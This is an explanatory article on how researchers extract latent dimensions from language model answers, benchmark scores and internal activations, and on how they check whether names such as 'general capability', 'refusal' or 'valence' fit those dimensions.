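# Validating and Labelling Latent Dimensions in AI Model Outputs and Internal Features

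## What is a latent dimension, and why is its name a claim that needs evidence?

A latent dimension is a scale that researchers infer from a pattern in many observations rather than observe directly. For example, people who agree with one statement on a questionnaire tend to agree with certain others, and a single number per person may reproduce much of that pattern. Psychologists have worked this way for over a century, and political scientists use similar mathematics to place parties and legislators on a left-right scale. Researchers now do the same with AI systems, especially large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots. They reduce thousands of answers, or the numbers that a network computes internally, to a few scales and give them names such as "truthfulness", "deference" or "left-right". A person chooses each name, or label, for a scale that the mathematics has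 produced, so the name can be wrong even when every calculation is correct.

### The Wordfish demonstration

In political science, *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts* (Slapin and Proksch, 2008) proposed Wordfish, an algorithm that estimates policy positions from word frequencies, and tried it on German parties between 1990 and 2005. *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013) then applied it to German party platforms and to press releases from US senators. For the platforms, the estimated positions separated the parties and matched expert judgements of how the parties had moved over time. For the press releases, the positions failed to separate Democrats from Republicans, which any left-right scale of such a polarised chamber has to do.

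The Wordfish scores did reflect a real difference among senators, but it was in how they present themselves. Grimmer had earlier used a different statistical model to measure how each senator balances taking positions against claiming credit, for example for money sent to the home state. The Wordfish scores correlated with that measure at 0.86.

Both measures come from the same press releases, so the two algorithms may merely have picked up the same quirk. Grimmer and Stewart have a check that partly guards against this, based on 500 releases that a research assistant sorted by hand. A second program used those releases to estimate how many credit-claiming releases each senator issued, and its estimates correlated at 0.96 with those from Grimmer's model. The interpretation of the scale as credit claiming therefore rests partly on a person's reading of the texts.

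Wordfish starts from a table with a row for each author, a column for each word, and a count in each cell. It treats the count of word j in the texts of author i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with the expected rate

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

- αᵢ reflects how much author i writes.
- ψⱼ reflects how common word j is across all the texts.
- θᵢ is the position of author i on the scale.
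- βⱼ is the weight of word j: how strongly, and in which direction, its use changes with position.

Suppose two authors write the same amount and their positions differ by 2. The model predicts that the author with the higher θ will use a word of weight 0.5 about 2.7 times as often as the other, since exp(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7. It also predicts that both will use a word of weight 0 equally often. The program searches for the positions and weights that make the observed word counts most probable.

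θ is the single number per author that best accounts for the differences in word use that remain after adjusting for text length and overall word frequency. Nothing in the model refers to ideology, so θ will order authors by ideology if that is their main difference, but by how often they announce grants to fire departments if they differ mainly in that. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every θ and every β leaves each product βⱼθᵢ, and therefore each predicted count, unchanged, so the user has to decide which end is "right".

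*Use Wordfish for Ideological Scaling* (Huang, 2017) gives a small example of this problem. Huang scored 42 members of an online debating forum using their posts about the 2016 US presidential election. Of these members, 22 described themselves as very conservative and 20 as very liberal, socialist or communist. Huang fixed the direction of the scale by requiring one user from the left to score below one from the right. The scores did not separate the two groups, and if anything the left scored higher. One run on 42 people is weak evidence about forum politics, but without the users' descriptions of themselves, Huang would have had no way of noticing that "ideology" was a poor name for the scores.

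The German results do not validate Wordfish in general either. *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts* applies the algorithm to German parties from 1969 to 2005 and reports that, when whole manifestos are analysed over so long a period, agenda effects (shifts in what the parties were talking about) dominate the estimates. A user who has validated the label "left-right" for a scale from one set of texts therefore has to validate it again for a scale from another.

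### Outputs and internal activations

Latent dimensions in AI come from a model's outputs (its answers, choices and test scores) or from its internal activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from model outputs. The researchers gave 50 language models 45 psychological questionnaires written for humans, one item at a time, and asked for a whole number in response to each item. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the resulting 50-by-45 table. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. They named the first the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpreted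 it, in part, as a model's readiness to endorse statements that it has feelings and bodily sensations.

Plisiecki and colleagues then tested this interpretation. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis scored items on six properties, and the analysis covered 289 items. Items about inner life tended to rise with the component (standardised coefficient 0.233). Social desirability had a larger coefficient in the opposite direction (−0.406), so a model can score high partly by giving unflattering answers. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component. The ratings support the label, but they support a name based on social desirability at least as well.

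In the example from activations, the names came first. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words and had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gives each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", a direction, which is a list of numbers. Projecting a new activation onto that direction gives a score. In one check, a user's message said they had taken a painkiller, and only the number of milligrams varied, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores changed with the dose, which is hard to explain if the directions respond only to emotional vocabulary.

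Choosing the name first does not guarantee that it is accurate. Stories about desperate people presumably differ from stories about calm people in plot and pace as well as in emotion, and an average includes all of these differences. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could affect the scores. They removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, but they think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

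### Three questions about a label

People often run together three questions that need different evidence:

- Is the pattern stable?
- Does it measure the concept named in the label?
- Does the model itself have the property named?

A pattern is stable if it reappears when researchers change the wording, draw new items or repeat the run. The Senate scale must have been quite stable, since random scores would not have correlated at 0.86 with anything, but it still failed as a measure of ideology.

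The "afraid" direction may be an excellent measure of fear as a concept in text, but that does not show that the model is frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves track the emotional state of any one character, including the assistant that the model plays. If a user writes that a burglar is at the door, the "afraid" score goes up. The researchers also found that adding the directions to the model's activations changed its stated preferences, so the link to behaviour is more than a correlation. On that basis they use the term "functional emotions", but stress that it does not imply subjective experience. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise say that their component concerns what models endorse about themselves and does not establish that the models have those experiences.

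One school treats the last two questions as inseparable. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On that view, a scale of "honesty" in language models is valid only if models have something that deserves to be called honesty and differences in it produce the differences in score. This standard seems unnecessary for someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers, but it is about right for someone who claims that a model is honest or left-wing.

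### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Psychologists describe this evidence in terms of reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity concerns whether it measures what its label names. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place the two on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

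The simplest kind is criterion validity, which is agreement with an independent measure of what one wants to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish two forms. In predictive validity, the criterion is measured after the test, as when test scores are compared with job performance a year later. In concurrent validity, the test and the criterion are measured at about the same time. Party membership was a concurrent criterion for the Senate scale.

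Often no criterion fully defines the property being measured. Cronbach and Meehl described construct validation for these cases. A construct is an attribute that a researcher postulates to explain performance on a test. They imagine a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it is weaker evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition interpretation then looks weak, and the anxiety interpretation holds up to the extent that a theory of anxiety predicts which measures X correlates with and which it barely does.

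Correlation with other measures of the same concept is evidence of convergent validity, and a lack of correlation with measures of different concepts is evidence of discriminant validity. Researchers tend to neglect the second kind of evidence. Campbell and Fiske revisit a 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence", in which three of the subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The sense-of-humour subtest, one of the three, correlated at 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from an ordinary test of mental alertness. These correlations gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate trait.

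A label must also fit evidence gathered after it was chosen. Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical investigator who uses factor analysis to explain the correlations among tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities in terms of a few shared dimensions. The investigator finds one large factor and interprets it as the "manipulation of words". But then a block-design puzzle with instructions in pantomime is found to depend heavily on the same factor. The earlier correlations still hold, but the purely verbal name is now doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl write that anyone who treats factors as "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof.

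A label needs reliability because random error limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. If the random errors of two measures are independent, the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. But a measure can also be reliable because it consistently picks up something other than the trait it is named after. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on honesty, courtesy, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The honesty ratings had a reliability of 0.80 but correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on the association test. That test's reliability was low (0.38), but it still allowed a correlation of up to about 0.55. The honesty ratings correlated at 0.74 with the courtesy ratings and at 0.78 with the drive ratings, which is almost as high as their own reliability.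 The likely cause is a halo effect, in which a general impression of a child influences every rating. This is a method effect, meaning shared variation that comes from how the traits are measured, and it would recur if the ratings were repeated.

A questionnaire that works well with people may not even be reliable with a language model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that reversing the order of questions, which makes little difference to people, can substantially change a model's responses. Indicators can also lose their meaning when applied to models. Faster processing is associated with higher intelligence in people, but smaller language models are typically faster without being more intelligent.

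In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of validation to the internals of language models. They studied a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones and so might be labelled "valence". In a text maze, an unavoidable wind carries the model's character to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. Each maze has two matched versions, and an announcement reveals the outcome three steps ahead in only one of them.

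The convergent evidence was good, since in all five model versions a direction fitted where the result appears as a number kept at least 87% of its above-chance ability to tell good from bad when read where the result appears as a sentence. If the direction tracks the outcome itself, an earlier announcement should make no difference once the result is known. This discriminant test gave poor results. A direction fitted on runs with an announcement kept only 24% to 55% of that ability on runs without one, although both stated the result in the same numerals. Some of the loss occurs because runs without an announcement are harder to read. In the main model, even a direction fitted on those runs scored only 0.670, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transferred direction scored 0.580, so it still lost about half of the separation attainable on those runs.

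This counts against the label if "valence" means how good the outcome was, but not if valence also depends partly on what one expected. Some theories hold the latter, and they predict that the announcement will matter. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with "aggressiveness". If one researcher means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify, before they intervene on a direction, which changes should affect its score and which should not.

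## How are dimensions extracted from a model's answers?

Extraction starts from a table in which each row is a respondent, usually an AI model, and each column is an item, such as a question, prompt or task. Each cell holds the score of one model's response to one item. The analysis reduces this table to a much smaller one with one or a few numbers for each model. It also produces loadings, which measure how closely each item follows each dimension. Researchers use the loadings to name the dimensions.

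### Items and scores

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, built such a table from the responses of 192 language models to eight public safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has a judge, such as a keyword match or another language model, that marks a response 1 if it is the desired kind and 0 otherwise. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a 1 generally means that the model refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful, it means that the model answered. A model that refuses everything therefore does well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Models' scores on these two benchmarks and a third refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, had an average correlation of −0.18. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, without changing any responses, raised the average to 0.78.

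The judge can also add noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues again collected responses from the same online services, the median service's marks changed on 2.8% of items in a benchmark with a stable classifier as judge, and on 25% in a benchmark whose judge applies a cut-off to text similarity.

The researchers dropped items on which every model got the same score, because an item that does not vary cannot correlate with anything. Extracted dimensions can therefore describe only ways in which the models differ. If all the models tested defer to users to the same degree, no dimension of deference will appear, even if they are all very deferential.

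### Principal component analysis

In an invented example, a researcher gives many models four items. Two measure how readily a model refuses a borderline request, and two measure how heavily it hedges an answer with warnings. Across models, the two refusal items correlate at 0.64, as do the two hedging items, and each refusal item correlates with each hedging item at 0.30.

The first component in PCA is the weighted sum of the items that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. If the researcher rescales each item to a variance of 1, the four items have a total variance of 4. The first component then weights all four equally and has a variance of 2.24, or 56% of the total. The second gives the refusal items and the hedging items weights of opposite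 sign and accounts for another 26%.

This result depends on the item pool. Each of the four items has a loading of 0.75 on the first component, which here is its correlation with the component. If the researcher adds two more refusal items that follow the same pattern of correlations, the refusal loadings rise to 0.82 and the hedging loadings fall to 0.58. The component then looks more like "refusal", although no model has changed its behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues addressed one version of this problem by giving each questionnaire a single standardised score, so that long questionnaires did not count for more than short ones. Their result still depends on which 45 questionnaires the study included, and three psychologists who knew the study's purpose drew up the initial list.

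PCA can be run without a theory of how the answers arose. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that interpreting the components as shared causes assumes that items have no errors or quirks of their own. If the wording of one benchmark causes certain models to answer incorrectly, PCA can only represent the resulting variation as part of the components. In the four-item example, the two leading components imply a correlation of 0.82 within each pair of items, but the actual correlation is 0.64.

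### Factor analysis

Factor analysis gives the item-specific variation its own term. For each model it assumes

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of the model's standardised item scores, f is its positions on the factors, L is the table of loadings, and e is whatever is specific to each item, including error. The effects of the factors add up in straight lines, and the item-specific parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. These assumptions imply a particular correlation matrix for the items:

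R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ

Here Φ holds the correlations among the factors, Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ holds the item-specific variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because of those zeros, the factors must account for every correlation between different items. The program searches for the loadings and variances that bring R as close as possible to the observed correlations. The researcher can then estimate each model's position on a factor, usually as a weighted sum of its answers.

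The extracted dimensions also depend on the type of correlation used. Two yes-or-no items may correlate weakly just because yes is a far more common answer to one than to the other. For answers in ordered categories, *FactorFlow* (Tuazon, Olea and Juayong, 2026) recommends polychoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between the continuous scales assumed to underlie the answers.

### How many factors?

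The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep, and a common aid is parallel analysis. A program generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and computes the variance of each successive component or factor in them. It keeps a factor from the real data only if that factor's variance exceeds what the factor of the same rank usually reaches in the random tables.

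Fit indices compare the correlations a model implies with the observed ones. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, and values below 0.06 conventionally indicate close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures improvement over a model in which nothing correlates, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

These criteria can disagree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed a table of 134 models by eight benchmark scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. Parallel analysis supported three factors in its factor-analytic version and two in its PCA version, while the RMSEA never reached close fit. In a separate analysis of the individual items, a criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two dimensions, but predictions of the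 responses of models left out of the fit were still improving slightly at four. The researchers regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion but report three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence that the third label refers to a real dimension therefore depends partly on which criterion is used.

### Rotation, sign and name

Even after the researcher has settled on a number of factors, the data leave their orientation open. A two-factor analysis of the invented example can give either of these sets of loadings:

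| Items | "General caution" | Contrast | "Refusal" | "Hedging" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refusal items | 0.686 | 0.412 | 0.776 | 0.194 |
| Both hedging items | 0.686 | −0.412 | 0.194 | 0.776 |

The loadings on the left suggest that models differ in general caution and, separately, in whether they express it by refusing or by hedging. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right, which suggest that models differ in refusal and in hedging, with a little overlap.

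With uncorrelated factors, the implied correlation between two items is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other:

- **Within a pair, before rotation:** 0.686² + 0.412² = 0.64
- **Within a pair, after rotation:** 0.776² + 0.194² = 0.64
- **Across pairs, before rotation:** 0.686² − 0.412² = 0.30
- **Across pairs, after rotation:** 2 × 0.776 × 0.194 = 0.30

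The item-specific variance is 0.36 throughout. Both sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations, so no fit index can be used to choose between the two sets of names. Any rotation T of the loadings L leaves these correlations unchanged, because TTᵀ is the identity matrix and (LT)(LT)ᵀ = LTTᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ.

If the factors can correlate, still more solutions fit the data. In one, the refusal items load 0.8 on one factor and zero on the other, the hedging items do the reverse, and the factors correlate at 0.47. The implied correlations are again 0.64 between items of the same kind and 0.30 between refusal and hedging items. This solution supports a third interpretation of the same data, in which refusal and hedging are separate but related tendencies.

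Four items are too few for a serious two-factor analysis, since the model has seven free loadings (after allowing for rotation) to fit six correlations. With more items, a good fit is harder to achieve and so more informative, but the factors can still be rotated without changing the fit.

In practice, researchers choose the orientation by convention. Varimax, a popular rotation method, favors factors on which some items load heavily and others hardly at all, so here it would produce "refusal" and "hedging". Leaving the factors unrotated would typically produce "general caution". There are good reasons to use varimax, mainly that people find its solutions easier to read, but that is not evidence about what makes models refuse.

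Researchers can also fix the orientation by assumption. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this for a model of benchmark scores. They choose "anchor" benchmarks that they assume measure one skill each, require certain anchor loadings to be zero or positive, and set the variance of each latent dimension to 1. These choices fix the rotation, sign and unit of the dimensions, but they also make a label such as "mathematical reasoning" partly an input to the analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers similarly set chosen loadings to zero beforehand, then test whether the restricted model still fits. A bad fit is evidence against the hypothesis, but a good fit does not rule out other models that imply the same correlations.

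Without such a constraint, a factor's sign is arbitrary, as with Wordfish. So Plisiecki and colleagues report the size but not the sign of the correlations between their questionnaire scores and the main component.

Researchers name the factors last. Tuazon and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a researcher looks for what the items with large loadings have in common. They acknowledge that this is subjective, and that researchers often fit and rotate several models before choosing the one that makes most sense. Their software uses a language model to draft the interpretation. This saves work, since seven factors and 50 items produce 350 loadings to read, but the draft is based on the same loadings, so it adds no new evidence for the label. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their own factor names "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs".

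### Item response theory

Factor analysis treats scores as continuous, which is awkward when every response is a 0 or a 1. Item response theory (IRT) models the probability of a 1 directly. In the two-parameter version,

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

- θ is the model's position on the dimension.
- b is the item's difficulty, the position at which a model has an even chance of scoring 1.
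- a is the item's discrimination, which says how sharply the probability changes around that point and plays much the same part as a loading.

If an item has b = 0 and a = 2, a model at θ = 1 scores 1 with probability 0.88, and a model at θ = −1 scores 1 with probability 0.12. If a is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the item separates the two models poorly.

This version of IRT assumes that one number per model, θ, is enough, and that the probability follows a smooth S-shaped curve in θ. It also assumes that, once θ is known, a model's response to one item gives no further information about its response to another. Two paraphrases of the same request would probably violate the last assumption, because a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the other for reasons specific to the request.

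The scale has no natural zero or unit, so software usually fixes both by assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. Psychometricians call θ "ability". The term suits an arithmetic test, but on a refusal benchmark a high θ just means that the model refuses more.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried simpler and more complex versions. A version that gave all items the same discrimination fitted significantly worse on all eight benchmarks. Adding a minimum probability, like a student's chance of guessing correctly on a multiple-choice test, clearly improved the fit only on HarmBench. They suggest that a lenient judge may be responsible, since it would pass some responses whatever the model did. If so, the extra parameter reflects the judge's leniency rather than a property of the models.

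### The Bradley-Terry model for choices

Some studies ask a model to choose between two options instead of scoring it on one item at a time. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a scale by giving each option i a score λᵢ and assuming that

log[P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

The rows of the table are now options, and the scale describes how one model (or a group of models) orders them. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The gap between each pair on the scale is log 4, or about 1.39, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the AI model will pick A over C about 94% of the time. If the AI model usually picks C over A, no single scale can represent its choices.

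A single scale may often be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for using more than one. The study had open-weight models make forced choices between every pair of items in four datasets. In one dataset, based on the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars, the model selects the person to sacrifice, and the researchers record that person as the "winner". A high score therefore means that the model is more willing to sacrifice that person, and reading it as the value placed on the person's life would reverse the result.

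In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 to compare all 5,151 pairs of 102 US senators three times. They asked which senator was more liberal, except for pairs of Republicans, where they asked which was more conservative because the model often replied that neither was "more liberal". The more conservative senator counted as the winner, and a tie counted as half a win for each. So the researchers named the dimension in the prompt, before any scaling. The resulting scale orders senators by the model's answers but doesn't assign a position to the model itself.

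Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, fixes one reference model at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) sets the same model to 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The same paper reports that removing a few preferences can change which models rank highest.

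Deciding what counts as a win is harder when an option stands for several things. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model chooses between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Values that support the chosen action get a win, and those that support the rejected action get a loss. The protocol then measures the strength of each of 16 values with Elo, the system used to rate chess players. If two values usually support the same actions, their ratings will tend to rise and fall together, even if only one of them influences the model's choices. The label on each rating depends on whoever decided which values support each action.

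### Few models and many items

Human test data often cover thousands of people and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas language model data cover far more questions than models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted several dimensions directly to individual items, they estimated up to about 25,000 parameters from data on 134 models and 5,055 items. With so few models, many pairs of items will correlate strongly by chance. Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis within a questionnaire only when the models with complete answers outnumbered the items, and otherwise used PCA. In four of their 135 analyses, fewer than five models had answered every item.

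In IRT, an item's estimated discrimination can grow without limit when the sample is small. If every model above some θ happens to pass the item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, and the best fit is a vertical step. A few more models might have included an exception, which would have brought the estimate down to an ordinary value.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a split-half check to measure how much of the items' fitted discrimination carried over to other models. They divided the AI models into two random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. Averaged over ten splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. These figures rose to 68% and 76% when the researchers regularised the fit with priors, which are assumptions about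 plausible parameter values that pull extreme estimates inwards.

Some loss is inevitable, because items chosen for extreme values in one sample tend to be less extreme in the next. Higher retention doesn't necessarily mean better estimates, because a strong enough prior would give every item the same discrimination and produce 100% retention whatever the data showed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter estimates unchanged, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The check only tests whether the estimates are stable, so an item can pass it and still have the wrong label.

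The effective sample size may also be smaller than the number of rows, because some of the models are closely related. Of the 192 models, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen line, and two catalogue entries seemed to be the same model under different names. When the table is split at random, related models end up in both halves, which probably makes results look more repeatable than they would be with unrelated models. Related models can still differ widely, though. On the main component found by Plisiecki and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two-thirds of the range across all the models.

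Kearns raises a more basic doubt about what population these models represent. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. The set of available models also changes quickly, so a factor that separates one year's models may not separate the next year's.

### Repeated runs and differences within a model

Running each model many times makes its average answer more precise, but each model is still only one data point in a comparison between models. Five models run 200 times each fill 1,000 rows of the table, yet any claim about how models differ is based on five cases. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to treat repeated responses as if they came from independent participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that doing so makes confidence intervals too narrow.

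Researchers cannot find the same dimensions by running one model repeatedly either. Plisiecki and colleagues sent each item in a separate request, with some randomness in the sampling of answers, so the random variation in a model's answer to one item is independent of the random variation in its answer to another. If a researcher grouped one model's answers into "runs", the expected correlation between items across those runs would be zero, however strongly the items correlated across models.

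Psychologists have found a version of this problem in people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. People who do well on one such task tend to do well on the others, so differences between people typically show a strong general factor. In each person's day-to-day variation, the general factor was much less prominent, and the pattern differed from one person to the next. *Person, Population, Mechanism* cites a similar result for emotion. More fearful people also avoided more, but the link between fear and avoidance within individuals varied, and for a few people it was negative.

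The same could easily happen with "general caution". Suppose some developers train their models to be careful and others do not. The careful developers' models will refuse more and hedge more, which produces the positive correlation of 0.30 between refusal and hedging items. But a single model may hedge instead of refusing, so the two would be negatively correlated across its answers to borderline requests. The factor would then be a real difference between models, and useful for comparing them, but would not correspond to a single tendency inside a model that makes it both refuse and hedge. To look for such a tendency, a researcher would have to vary something that can affect many answers at once, such as the instructions at the start of a conversation, and analyse each model's variation separately.

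## Do factors found across benchmarks measure what they are called?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and several research groups have found a dominant factor in the scores. They usually call it "general capability", or G, after the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 for human test scores.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, where each entry is one model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first principal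 component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) obtained 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks. In tests of people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

These are not three independent confirmations, since Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The percentages are also less informative than they look. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

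r + (1 − r)/K

Zhu's 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79. The formula then gives a share of 81%, close to the actual figure. With five benchmarks, the share would be 20% even if none correlated. So a high percentage mostly means that the scores correlate strongly, which could have several causes. The models may differ in a common ability or in size, their shared training data may raise many scores together, or the benchmarks may duplicate one another.

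### Size and release date

Kearns tested the size explanation on 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. Models' scores on this factor correlated with their number of parameters (adjustable values inside the network), with R² = 0.474. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and suspects the same of the "Artificial General Ability" factor that Ilić and Gignac reported from 591 models.

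To separate size from capability, Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several latent capabilities, and these produce its benchmark scores, with some error. The statistical model also assumes that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This analysis produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, in place of one dominant factor, and Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. The three factors also still correlate with size.

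Kearns's prediction test is more informative about whether the factors contain anything besides size. Kearns held out each subtask in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between these capabilities and the held-out subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.561 using size alone, 1.473 using principal components and 1.156 using Kearns's model. If the components and factors reflected only size, they should not have beaten it by so much. They may still reflect other aspects of scale, since a parameter count doesn't include how much text a model was trained on. The advantage of Kearns's model over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

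Developers often keep the parameter counts of frontier models secret, so Zhu used release date instead. Models' positions on the first factor tracked release date (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. In a similar analysis by Krakauer, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

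Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, so someone who wants to know whether tall children know more words should adjust for age. It is less clear whether to adjust AI models' scores for release date. Zhu points out that newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any artefact. The adjustments do suggest that "newer models are better at everything" is only part of the explanation, because some models still do generally better or worse than their release dates predict.

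Nobody has tested the training-data explanation this directly. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. Either could raise many scores together without any common ability underlying them. Researchers would need to know what each model was trained on to test this, and none of these analyses includes that information.

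The strength of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the drop fits Kearns's warning that factors may not last from one year's models to the next.

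### Duplicate benchmarks and narrower names

Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their factor both as general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. New kinds of test can help distinguish these interpretations, since a general ability should also improve scores on those. The researchers adapted three neuropsychology tests, which involve completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours a fairly general ability. But scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated with the standard average at only 0.09. Both figures are imprecise because the sample of models is so small.

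If one factor explains most of the differences between models, narrower labels need separate evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, covers eight subject areas, and people often read the subject scores as measures of separate capabilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested this reading with 29 models and 428 questions. If chemistry and mathematics were distinct abilities, questions from the same subject should tend to separate the same models.

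The researchers found little sign that models have separate abilities in different subjects. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three leading components of the responses. In simulations where the models differed in only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average, and values up to 4.2% were not unusual. The method could have detected a difference of reasonable size, because it found simulated subject abilities that correlated at 0.8 79% of the time. However, one of the four tests gave a different result. Models' accuracies in different subjects had a median rank correlation of 0.43, whereas a single ability would produce about 0.68. The subject scores may therefore contain some information beyond a single overall ability, but they are weak evidence that a model has a distinct ability in, say, chemistry.

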